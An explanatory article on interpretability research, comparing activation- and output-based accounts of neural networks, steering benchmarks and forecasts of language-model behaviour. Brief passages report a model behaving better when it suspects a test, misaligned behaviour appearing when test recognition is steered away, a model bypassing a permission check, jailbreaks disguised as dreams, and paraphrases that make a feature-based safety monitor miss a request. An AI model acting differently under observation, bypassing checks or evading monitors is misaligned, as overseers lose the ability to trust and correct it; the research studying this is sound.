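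Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing fine-grained concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each feature or neuron contained the phrase. On Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons. Although no single neuron was dedicated to a phrase, neurons still carried information about the phrases, since a classifier using eight neurons identified them almost as accurately as one using eight transcoder features.

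The advantage also depended on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen3-4B, one training method gave 21.7% and another 2.6%, although classifiers using the two transcoders were similarly accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases separately or the transcoder creates the distinction. Testing this would require changing the proposed phrase feature and checking whether later layers respond as expected.

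### Showing that activity is irrelevant

Supporters of the activation standard can reply that activity with no effect on the test data may matter on other inputs. Suppose the network in the two-activation example actually returns

$$v + \text{ReLU}(u - 12)$$

On the test inputs, u is never above 10, so the second term is always zero, and copying u from one test input to another doesn't change the output. But on a new input with u=15 and v=1, the network returns 4, while an approximation that ignores u returns 1. An experimenter could discover this dependence on u by setting u to 15, but would not know from the test data whether the network ever reaches that state on its own.

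Part of a real network can be unused on a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains that this happens if the part's weights read only from directions where the activations are zero, or if a ReLU neuron stays off. Either condition can change on the next input.

A narrow task can make most of a network look unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) held all but about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's more than 450,000 MLP neurons at their average values, and the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct singular or plural verb. Most of the other neurons presumably serve different tasks.

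A sparse autoencoder's leftover error also depends on its training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text captured regular patterns in Gemma 2 9B's activations that general-purpose autoencoders left in their errors. This is a reason not to dismiss the errors as noise, though it does not show that the model uses those patterns. Such errors can have a large combined effect. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions could degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%.

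Testing only small changes is not enough to show that activity is irrelevant either. *ScopeSAE* (2026) examined the part of the activations that its sparse autoencoder left out. This part was nearly at right angles to the direction in which small changes most affect the prediction, so it should have had little effect. Yet the model predicted text better without it, and adding most of it back raised the average loss by 0.33. Someone who wants an accurate predictor can leave this activity out, but an explanation of the original model has to include it because it helps produce the model's mistakes.

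A stricter test removes supposedly irrelevant parts in many combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses this test to train a method that divides a network's weights into components and marks which ones are needed for each input. An adversarial search looks for the partial removals of unmarked components that disrupt the output most, and the method learns to keep the output stable despite these removals. The largest model studied had 67 million parameters and four layers.

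Passing such a test is much better evidence of irrelevance than a low average replacement error, but it covers only the inputs tested. Predicting activations offers some protection against errors on other inputs. In the example, an approximation that reproduces u=15 will give the right output if it passes that value to the original network's later layers. A separate account of the whole network would also need the rule that u matters above 12, which it could lack even if it predicted every value of u correctly.

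## Does success in prediction bring control?

Neuroscientists have tested, in monkeys and people, whether an account that predicts a system's internal activity also helps people control the system. Interpretability researchers have run similar tests on language models. In both fields, accounts that predict well have sometimes given people little control, though for partly different reasons.

### How neuroscientists score a model of the brain

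Neural predictivity began as a way of comparing artificial networks with brains. Researchers show an animal some images and record how strongly its neurons respond. They run the same images through an artificial network, take the activations x from one layer, and fit a regression that predicts a neuron's response:

$$\hat y = w \cdot x + b$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The researchers then predict the neuron's responses to new images, and the raw score is the correlation between these predictions and the recordings. Even a perfect model could not score 1, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the animal sees the same image. The researchers estimate the best score this noise allows, called the ceiling, and correct the raw score for it.

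The Brain-Score platform ranks artificial networks on many benchmarks of this kind. In an example from its documentation, a model has a raw score of 0.225 on recordings from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. The ceiling is 0.816, so the final score is (0.225/0.816)², or 0.076, which is roughly the share of the predictable variation that the model accounts for.

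In Brain-Score, whoever submits a model also specifies which of its layers best predicts each brain region, according to BERG, a toolkit that uses Brain-Score's models to simulate neural recordings. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, object that this freedom may reward superficial matches. A network can predict each region well separately even if its layers do not pass information on as the brain's regions do.

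They also show that two equally good predictors can imply different roles for the parts of a network. They fitted two regressions from the same layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to the average response of a face-selective area in one person's brain. One penalised large weights, while the other allowed no negative weights and pushed most to zero. The two predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

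For each regression, the researchers then disabled the 1% of AlexNet's units with the largest weights and measured which of 1,000 image categories the network became worse at recognising. The two sets of impairments had a correlation of only 0.149. Several of the categories most impaired under the sparse regression, such as trombones, had faces in their images, whereas those most impaired under the other regression included container ships. The experiment disabled units in AlexNet, not neurons in a brain, so it cannot show which regression correctly describes the face area.

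A medical example in The Transmitter's *Trading places* shows why something that predicts an outcome may not control it. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by increasing dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A headache may therefore predict that a patient's other symptoms will improve, but taking a painkiller for the headache will not make those symptoms worse again.

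### Driving neurons with images

In the neuroscience experiments, control means making neurons fire more or less by showing an animal or a person a suitable image. The experimenters do not try to change anyone's behaviour. Of the four kinds of test, they use the one that checks activations after an intervention on the input.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial neural network to design images for monkeys. A computer repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels in whatever way most increased the response that the network predicted. The images pushed chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, above their naturally occurring levels of activity. The method also gave the experimenters some independent control over the neurons in a population, although they acknowledged that this control was imperfect. They told MIT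 News that the model was already useful, whether or not people understood how it worked.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did something similar with human volunteers in a brain scanner. They used about 78,000 activations in an ordinary image classifier to predict brain responses to film clips, then made images meant to activate each of five brain regions. In both of the people they first tested, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and one in the other. Images based on four people's data also activated the intended regions in four new people, and the effect was statistically significant in three of the five regions.

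These experiments aimed only to produce a strong response. Making a neuron respond at a chosen level is harder. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this harder test to compare two versions of ResNet-50, another image classifier. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to fool it. Both versions predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's IT cortex about equally well.

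For each of the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers took ten photographs and used each version of ResNet-50 to make 11 variants of every photograph. The variants were supposed to produce evenly spaced responses, ranging from well below to well above the response to the original. The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same monkey, and they later repeated the experiment with a second monkey. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and actual responses.

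| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The ordinary network mostly altered textures such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained one emphasised the outlines of faces. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

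Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports a larger version with five macaques, ten networks and neurons from three parts of the visual system. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones again gave the best control.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), the same group lists three findings from its wider evaluation and offers a common explanation for them:

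- Strong prediction did not ensure control.
- Models that failed at control tended to add fine detail to the images, which had little effect on the neurons.
- Some of these models could still predict which images from *other* models would work.

The explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary much more in some features than in others. Fine detail in particular contributes little variance. Suppose a neuron's true weights are w*, and a regression learns w = w* + e, where e is the error. If the features vary independently, with variance λₖ for feature k, the average squared error in the predictions (leaving out the neuron's own noise) is

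$$\sum_k \lambda_k e_k^2$$

A large error in one weight therefore does little harm to prediction if the feature hardly varies. But to raise the predicted response, the computer moves the image along w itself. A step of length 1 in that direction changes the neuron's real response by

$$\frac{w^* \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

and the variances no longer appear, so nothing discounts the error.

Suppose there are two features, coarse shape with a variance of 100 and fine texture with a variance of 0.01. The neuron responds only to shape, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression has learned (1, 3). On natural images, the wrong texture weight adds 9×0.01 = 0.09 to the squared error, which is negligible beside the neuron's response variance of 100. The two steps in the table have the same length.

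| Change to the image | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Along the learned weights: shape +0.32, texture +0.95 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Along the true weights: shape +1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows a failure of control, since the image changes mostly in texture and the neuron barely responds. The second row shows that the same regression can correctly predict the neuron's response to an image made by a better model.

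An error of this size is not far-fetched. In ordinary regression, the expected squared error in a weight is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\lambda_k}$$

where σ² is the variance of the neuron's noise and n is the number of images. With 1,000 images and a noise variance of 90, the typical error is 0.03 for the shape weight but 3 for the texture weight. Wang and colleagues similarly use sample size, noise and the number of features to predict when control will fail. If they are right, showing the animal more images should improve control even when the prediction score has almost stopped rising.

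However, the experiments used ridge regression, which shrinks weights that the data barely constrain, so the real errors are probably smaller than this formula implies. The theory also assumes linear regression, whereas the computer made its images by working back through every layer of a deep network. The theory explains how a good predictor can fail, but adversarial training may help for other reasons too.

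*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) concludes that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting neural activity and finding the right mechanism. It compares models with brains using the kinds of mapping that relate one animal's responses to another's. These mappings predicted neural activity very accurately and still distinguished one brain area from another.

Better predictors may also represent more of what the brain represents. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight kinds of network to predict activity in the visual cortex of freely moving mice, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could read visual properties from the networks' activations. The classifier tended to read orientation and contrast more accurately from networks that predicted the mice's neurons better, with correlations across the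 eight of 0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for contrast. Yet for two networks with nearly identical prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, the classifier was 78% and 61% accurate at identifying which of eight orientations a pattern had. The prediction score is therefore a poor guide to how two networks with similar scores differ.

None of these experiments shows that driving a neuron changes what an animal does. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks neuroscientists should focus on whether neural changes alter behaviour, and does not require a model to match neural activity exactly. Researchers can build an observed neural change into an artificial network and test whether its performance changes as an animal's or a person's does. When people pay attention to a location, for example, neurons respond more strongly and also shift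 the area they respond to. In one such network, the stronger responses alone were enough to explain the improvement in performance. An account that predicted only the shifts, however accurately, would not have explained that improvement.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Researchers can change a language model's activations directly and observe its behaviour. They often look for a direction in the activations that detects a concept, then steer along it to try to produce the concept. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note several reports that the best direction for predicting behaviour was not the best one for steering it. They call this a predict/control discrepancy.

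Two correlated activations are enough for prediction to succeed without bringing control. Suppose u and v both average 1 when a text is about dogs and −1 when it is not. Their noise is independent, with a variance of 0.1 in u and 1 in v. Later layers use only v to set how much the model writes about dogs. The table assumes normally distributed noise and equal numbers of both kinds of text.

| Direction (u, v) | Accuracy at detecting dogs | Rise in v after a step of length 1 |
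|---|---|---|
| Best linear detector: (1, 0.1) | Over 99.9% | 0.10 |
| Difference between the two averages: (1, 1) | 97% | 0.71 |
| What later layers use: (0, 1) | 84% | 1.00 |

The best detector relies on u because u is less noisy, but changing u has no effect. Ranking the directions by detection gives the opposite order to ranking them by control.

More data would not close this gap. In the theory about neurons, the regression predicts the quantity experimenters want to control, but gets some weights wrong because its data are limited. A dog detector predicts a label, and putting most of the weight on u is correct for that task. With enough data, a regression trained to predict how much the model writes about dogs would instead arrive at v.

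Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that attention layers may create such pairs routinely. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Here t is the activation vector at a token and A is a matrix that moves the previous token's information into a different set of directions. If the direction v_tox marked toxic content before this layer, then after it v_tox means that the current word is toxic and Av_tox means that the previous one was. If researchers train a detector only on the last word of each prompt, and that word is always something harmless like "the", they will find Av_tox. Subtracting Av_tox may do little to make the model's next words less toxic if later layers depend more on v_tox. The most effective change would probably subtract different amounts of each. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, and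 it describes how a gap between prediction and control could arise but doesn't measure one.

### Success and coherence

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how well several interpretability methods could steer a model's output. They used ten topics, including chess, coffee and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for the model's favourite joke. For each method, they strengthened the feature for a topic, let the model write 30 tokens and checked whether the topic's name appeared. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that contained the name.

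A strong enough change can force a word into almost any text, so they also measured coherence. Another language model rated each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The correlation between its ratings and people's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the text. A good method should have a high success rate without much loss of coherence.

The comparison included sparse autoencoders, linear probes, steering vectors, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The steering vectors were differences between average activations on contrasting sentences. The logit lens uses the model's final step to turn an earlier layer's activations into token scores, so each of its features corresponds to one token. The tuned lens adds a learned correction. Bhalla and colleagues had to devise a way to run both lenses backwards, from a change in a token's score to a change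 in the activations.

Every probe detected its topic with 100% accuracy on training and test sentences in all four models. Yet probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders needed much larger changes than the two lenses to steer reasonably well. The lenses reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while keeping coherence within one point of normal, and the other methods had clearly worse trade-offs between success and coherence. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

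The success rate is a crude measure, based on whether the output contains a particular word. One text generated with a sparse autoencoder began "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree", which counts as a success because it contains "yoga". The test also suits the lenses, whose features are tokens. For three broader concepts (religion, gendered language and French), no method of changing activations was consistently good, and the logit lens could not be used for French.

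### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detection and steering on many more concepts. The concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, with 500 sampled for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model then wrote passages containing each concept. In the detection test, a method must distinguish new passages containing the concept from other passages, including some that use a related word in a different sense, such as a mention of a river bank when the concept is about finance.

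In the steering test, the model follows ordinary instructions while a method tries to insert the concept. A judge model gives scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), and AxBench takes their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the result 0. This penalises a method that produces the concept by ruining the text. The researchers tuned the strength of each intervention on half of the instructions and scored the intervention on the other half.

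Prompting was best for steering, followed by finetuning, which retrains the model. Methods that read activations were best for detection, including one that takes the difference between average activations. Sparse autoencoders did worse than this simple method at both steering and detection.

Wu and colleagues also introduced rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it. One part of the training objective rewards recognising the concept, and another rewards making the example passages more probable when the direction is added to the activations. ReFT-r1 was competitive on both tests, so a direction that detects a concept well can also produce it, at least when training rewards both.

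Sparse autoencoders have two disadvantages in this comparison. As in the MIB benchmark, they are measured against methods trained to find the target concept, here from 144 labelled examples. Their score also depends on the automatic description of each feature. A wrong description lowers the score, because the autoencoder is then tested on producing a concept that its feature never represented.

Later work challenges the ranking. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applied AxBench's ratings to two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using material from several Stack Exchange forums, and found that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Before AxBench, another team had found that they were the best option for a narrower task, stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code. Sparse autoencoders' poor scores on AxBench therefore reflect particular features, labels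 and tasks, and do not show that the method is bad at steering in general.

### Features tied to inputs and outputs

In a sparse autoencoder, a row of the encoder matrix U reads a feature and a column of the decoder matrix D writes it. Descriptions of a feature usually come from the text that activates it, so they cover what the row reads, but steering depends on how later layers use what the column writes.

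The inputs that activate a feature can be quite different from the outputs it promotes. A feature that is active on "Dallas" may help activate the model's representation of Texas, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku example. Strengthening it would then make the model more likely to mention Texas or Austin, and a test that counted only the word "Dallas" would record a failure. The feature's description would correctly identify its input but would not help predict the output.

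Bhalla and colleagues found indirect evidence of such a division when they compared the directions in which different methods changed the activations for the same topic. The directions from sparse autoencoders were somewhat similar to those from probes and steering vectors, but almost at right angles to those from the two lenses, even when all the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the first three methods tend to represent text the model has already read, a tendency that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also noted in 2025, while the lenses represent what it is about to write. This explanation is a guess, but the comparison shows that very different changes can produce the same word.

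Anyone who wants to steer a model should therefore choose features by their effect on next-token probabilities, and not only by the text that activates them. Features tied to the input may be better for monitoring what the model has detected, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if they steer badly.

### When poor steering counts against an account

A probe that detects yoga perfectly still shows where the information can be found, even if steering along the probe's direction doesn't make the model write about yoga. Poor steering matters only if someone also claims that the model *uses* that direction to write about yoga.

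Even then, the problem may be the intervention. The change may be too small or at the wrong token, or later parts of the network may compensate for it. The change may also do unintended damage. In the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, steering with a sparse autoencoder meant replacing the original activations with a reconstruction, which changed them substantially even before anyone strengthened a feature. A poor result could therefore come from the reconstruction error rather than the feature.

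The evidence from monkeys is harder to dismiss. An ordinary ResNet-50 predicted how strongly particular neurons would respond to particular images, but when experimenters showed monkeys those images, the responses often did not match the predictions. This failure of control was also a failure to predict responses to a new kind of image. But some of the models that failed at control could still identify effective images made with other models, so they were partly right about what the neurons respond to. Their errors were concentrated in directions that tests with natural images hardly cover.

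A similar check is possible in language models. If a feature for yoga steers badly, researchers can prompt the model to write about yoga, which usually works, and see whether the feature becomes active. If it stays inactive, it probably doesn't represent what its label says. If it becomes active, they can suppress it and rerun the prompt. If the model then mentions yoga less, this suggests that it uses the feature and that the original way of strengthening the feature was poor. If nothing changes, the model may not need the feature, or other parts may be compensating.

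Successful steering is not enough to confirm an account either. To test one, a researcher needs to use it to predict, before making a particular change, what that change will do, including which outputs should stay the same.

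## Which standard helps to foresee behaviour in new situations?

People who deploy a model want to know what it will do on untried inputs. Supporters of the activation standard expect the model's internal steps to be the best guide, since the same steps will run on the new inputs. Supporters of the output standard would trust an account that has predicted outputs correctly, even if it leaves out internal activity. Researchers can compare these claims by predicting the model's behaviour with and without information about its internals, then checking what it does.

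### Forecasting the effect of an edited prompt

Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when they were renamed a and b and nothing else changed.

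Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases with an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in up to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. Another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
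4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The researchers used only the measured rates and did not assume that the explanations were true. They turned the rates into claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the agent had thought worth trying.

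A predictor model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The three tools tested were a sparse autoencoder with a description of each feature, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations it receives as input. Predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

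The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
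| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools still didn't help Opus when the researchers studied a second model, when Opus made more tool calls, or after another model had spent a night improving each tool's instructions.

### Why the tools did not help

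The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor wrongly answered that the default did not matter. Without them, it had leaned towards the right answer.

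The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Only 3 of 479 true claims had an NLA description that explicitly stated the causal link, according to a judge model. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs are needed to suggest explanations. They gave two Claude models, whose training ended before the NLA paper appeared, descriptions of four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including the Russian reply to an English prompt. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

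This is good evidence against treating a description of activations as evidence of what caused a behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the activation standard, because none of the three tools computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's. An account that did so might connect the activations to the cause of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether finding the answer requires access to weights or circuits, or whether better tools could find it in the activations. The study also excluded interventions such as steering and patching, so it did not test the methods that supporters of the output standard favour.

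### Situations that are hard to stage

Anyone with access to Gemma could have settled these claims by editing the prompt. Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, writes in a comment on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that tools which read internals are most likely to help when such experiments are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. To check this from behaviour alone, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm. Marks still counts the result against the tools, because he thought they could plausibly have helped.

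When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steered away from recognising tests, it showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of 8%, which ordinary tests had missed. Finding this did not require an explanation that could predict the model's activations. But nobody has measured how often the model is misaligned in situations it believes are real, so the 8% is a forecast that has not had the kind of check CHIVE provides.

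Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simple steering direction in that work, although researchers had hoped the autoencoders would find cleaner directions for concepts. Google DeepMind also got disappointing results with sparse autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data. Its team recommends that researchers who already know what they are looking for build a dataset for it instead of using sparse autoencoders.

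Companies also use activation tools to interpret what a model has already done. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a report that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check when it viewed doing so as illegitimate. That is a forecast about a different situation. They recommend confirming such forecasts with an intervention where possible, and separating what the tool revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript.

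### Learning from familiar inputs

A model's internal workings can help predict its behaviour usefully even without a correct causal account. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two parentheses of each kind but is not properly nested.

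The researchers examined attention only on familiar strings. In some models, certain heads distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, yet ablating the heads showed that some had made models less likely to apply it. In a second experiment, on turning English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablation did not change the model's behaviour on new sentences.

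So an activation can reliably indicate a rule without helping to carry it out. However, the forecast relied on comparing many similarly trained models, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a commercial model to compare. The experiment also shows that a model's good behaviour on familiar inputs is not enough to predict its behaviour on new ones. Some one-layer models classified familiar strings almost perfectly but judged new strings by their first symbol alone.

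Within a single model, forecasts of behaviour seem to be better when they are based on parts with a known causal role. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. One task is to decide whether an item's price lies between two others. The model is less accurate when the prices are in lira instead of dollars, although the comparison is the same.

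They first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model holds the intermediate results on familiar questions. For a new question, they copied those results into runs on familiar questions and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had given to the new one. If it did, the answer had probably come from the usual mechanism, so they predicted that it was correct. The estimate averages over k familiar runs:

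$$P(y \mid v) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(y \mid v, b_i)$$

Here y is the answer to the new question, v is the copied part of the activations, and bᵢ is the rest of the activations in familiar run i. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the question in lira. If copying v into four familiar runs gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.85. A score of 0.3 would suggest that the "yes" came from something other than v.

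Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUROC on unfamiliar data by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or probes on activations chosen without causal tests. On familiar data, it was about as good as confidence or slightly better. The result supports testing an explanation by intervention before using it to forecast. But the method needs a known mechanism, and it predicts whether an answer will be right, not which mistake the model will make.

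### Do features survive a paraphrase?

A forecast based on features is fragile if the features change whenever somebody rewords the input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders on five open-weight models. They compared the sets of the 20 most active features before and after a change, A and B, using the Jaccard index:

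$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 10 of the 20 features stay the same, the two sets together contain 30 distinct features, so J is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap, averaged across layers, when one word changes to a synonym and when a language model rephrases the sentence.

| Model | Sparse autoencoder: synonym | Sparse autoencoder: rephrased | Transcoder: synonym | Transcoder: rephrased |
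|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

These scores describe a worst case rather than a typical paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that a set of paraphrases produced at one word, drew the smallest box that contained them all, and searched inside it for the point that changed the features most. If two paraphrases give activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which perhaps no paraphrase produces.

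Their example of a safety failure comes from such a search. It starts from a request for help to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment and a box built from synonym swaps such as "somebody" for "someone". At the point they found, all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight. A monitor that relied on those features would miss the request, but the example does not show that any actual rewording would do this.

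A search can find a bad point but can't rule out a worse one, so Ladner and Althoff also calculated guarantees that hold everywhere in the box. For each feature, they worked out the lowest and highest values it could take. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. For example, suppose we track the top two of three features, whose values can range over 7–9, 3–6 and 2–4. The first is certain to stay because neither of the others can reach 7, but the second is not, because both others can exceed 3.

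They used a similar calculation to limit how far the approximation could be from the original. For each box, they found a number δ such that

$$\lvert h_j - \hat h_j \rvert \le \delta \quad \text{for every activation } j \text{ and every point in the box}$$

where h is the original value and ĥ is the approximation's. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically certify a δ below 1 for the sparse autoencoder. That is no larger than some of the changes that the altered inputs cause in the model itself. In later layers, both the certified limit and the worst error found by searching were much larger.

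Retraining a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder to keep errors small throughout each box cut the certified limit by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on unaltered text from 74 to 14, but reconstruction of that text became slightly worse, and only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive. In a separate test with very small boxes of a fixed size, retraining raised the typical limit from about 11 to 30. The benefit therefore depends on how large a change one wants to guard against.

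Unstable features may still be correct, because a faithful account should change when the model treats two sentences differently. GPT-2 changed its most likely next word on 21% of the paraphrases with a single synonym, and Ladner and Althoff accept that this fragility may explain much of the remaining instability. To separate the model's fragility from errors in the features, researchers could compare the overlap for paraphrases that changed the model's prediction with the overlap for those that did not.

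### Training an explainer to predict behaviour

Descriptions of activations may predict behaviour badly because nobody trained the tools that produce them to predict it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes prediction the training objective. An encoder reduces the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at each token to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder, a modified copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and a question about the model's behaviour. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

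Training starts with ordinary web text. Llama reads two consecutive stretches of 16 tokens, and the encoder passes on concepts from the second. The decoder then learns to predict the next 16 tokens, s₁ to s₁₆, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \ln p\big(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,E(a)\big)$$

where E(a) is the encoder's list of concepts. After this, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the person is married.

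One test of the system used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases from the activations on the prompt alone. Asking Llama directly, or showing it the transcript, worked less than 30% of the time. On another kind of trick, the list of concepts left out too much, and performance more than tripled when the decoder received the full activations.

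The list also lets people check a surprising answer. Llama often gives the wrong answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, so in this case an intervention supports the explanation.

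However, these comparisons used weaker baselines than CHIVE did. The other methods relied on Llama or on a decoder built from it, while CHIVE's baseline was a much stronger model reading the transcript. Such a model might also have recognised the disguised requests. Sparse autoencoders were also better at finding features directly related to a concept that the researchers had added to Llama's activations.

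Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) that this approach can join the two sides' goals. Steinhardt thinks that pragmatic researchers too often neglect how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious programme is indirect and may be impossible. Steinhardt instead proposes training an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about a network's internals. People can check the assistant's answers against the network's behaviour, and a bottleneck such as the list of concepts lets them read some of what it has learned.

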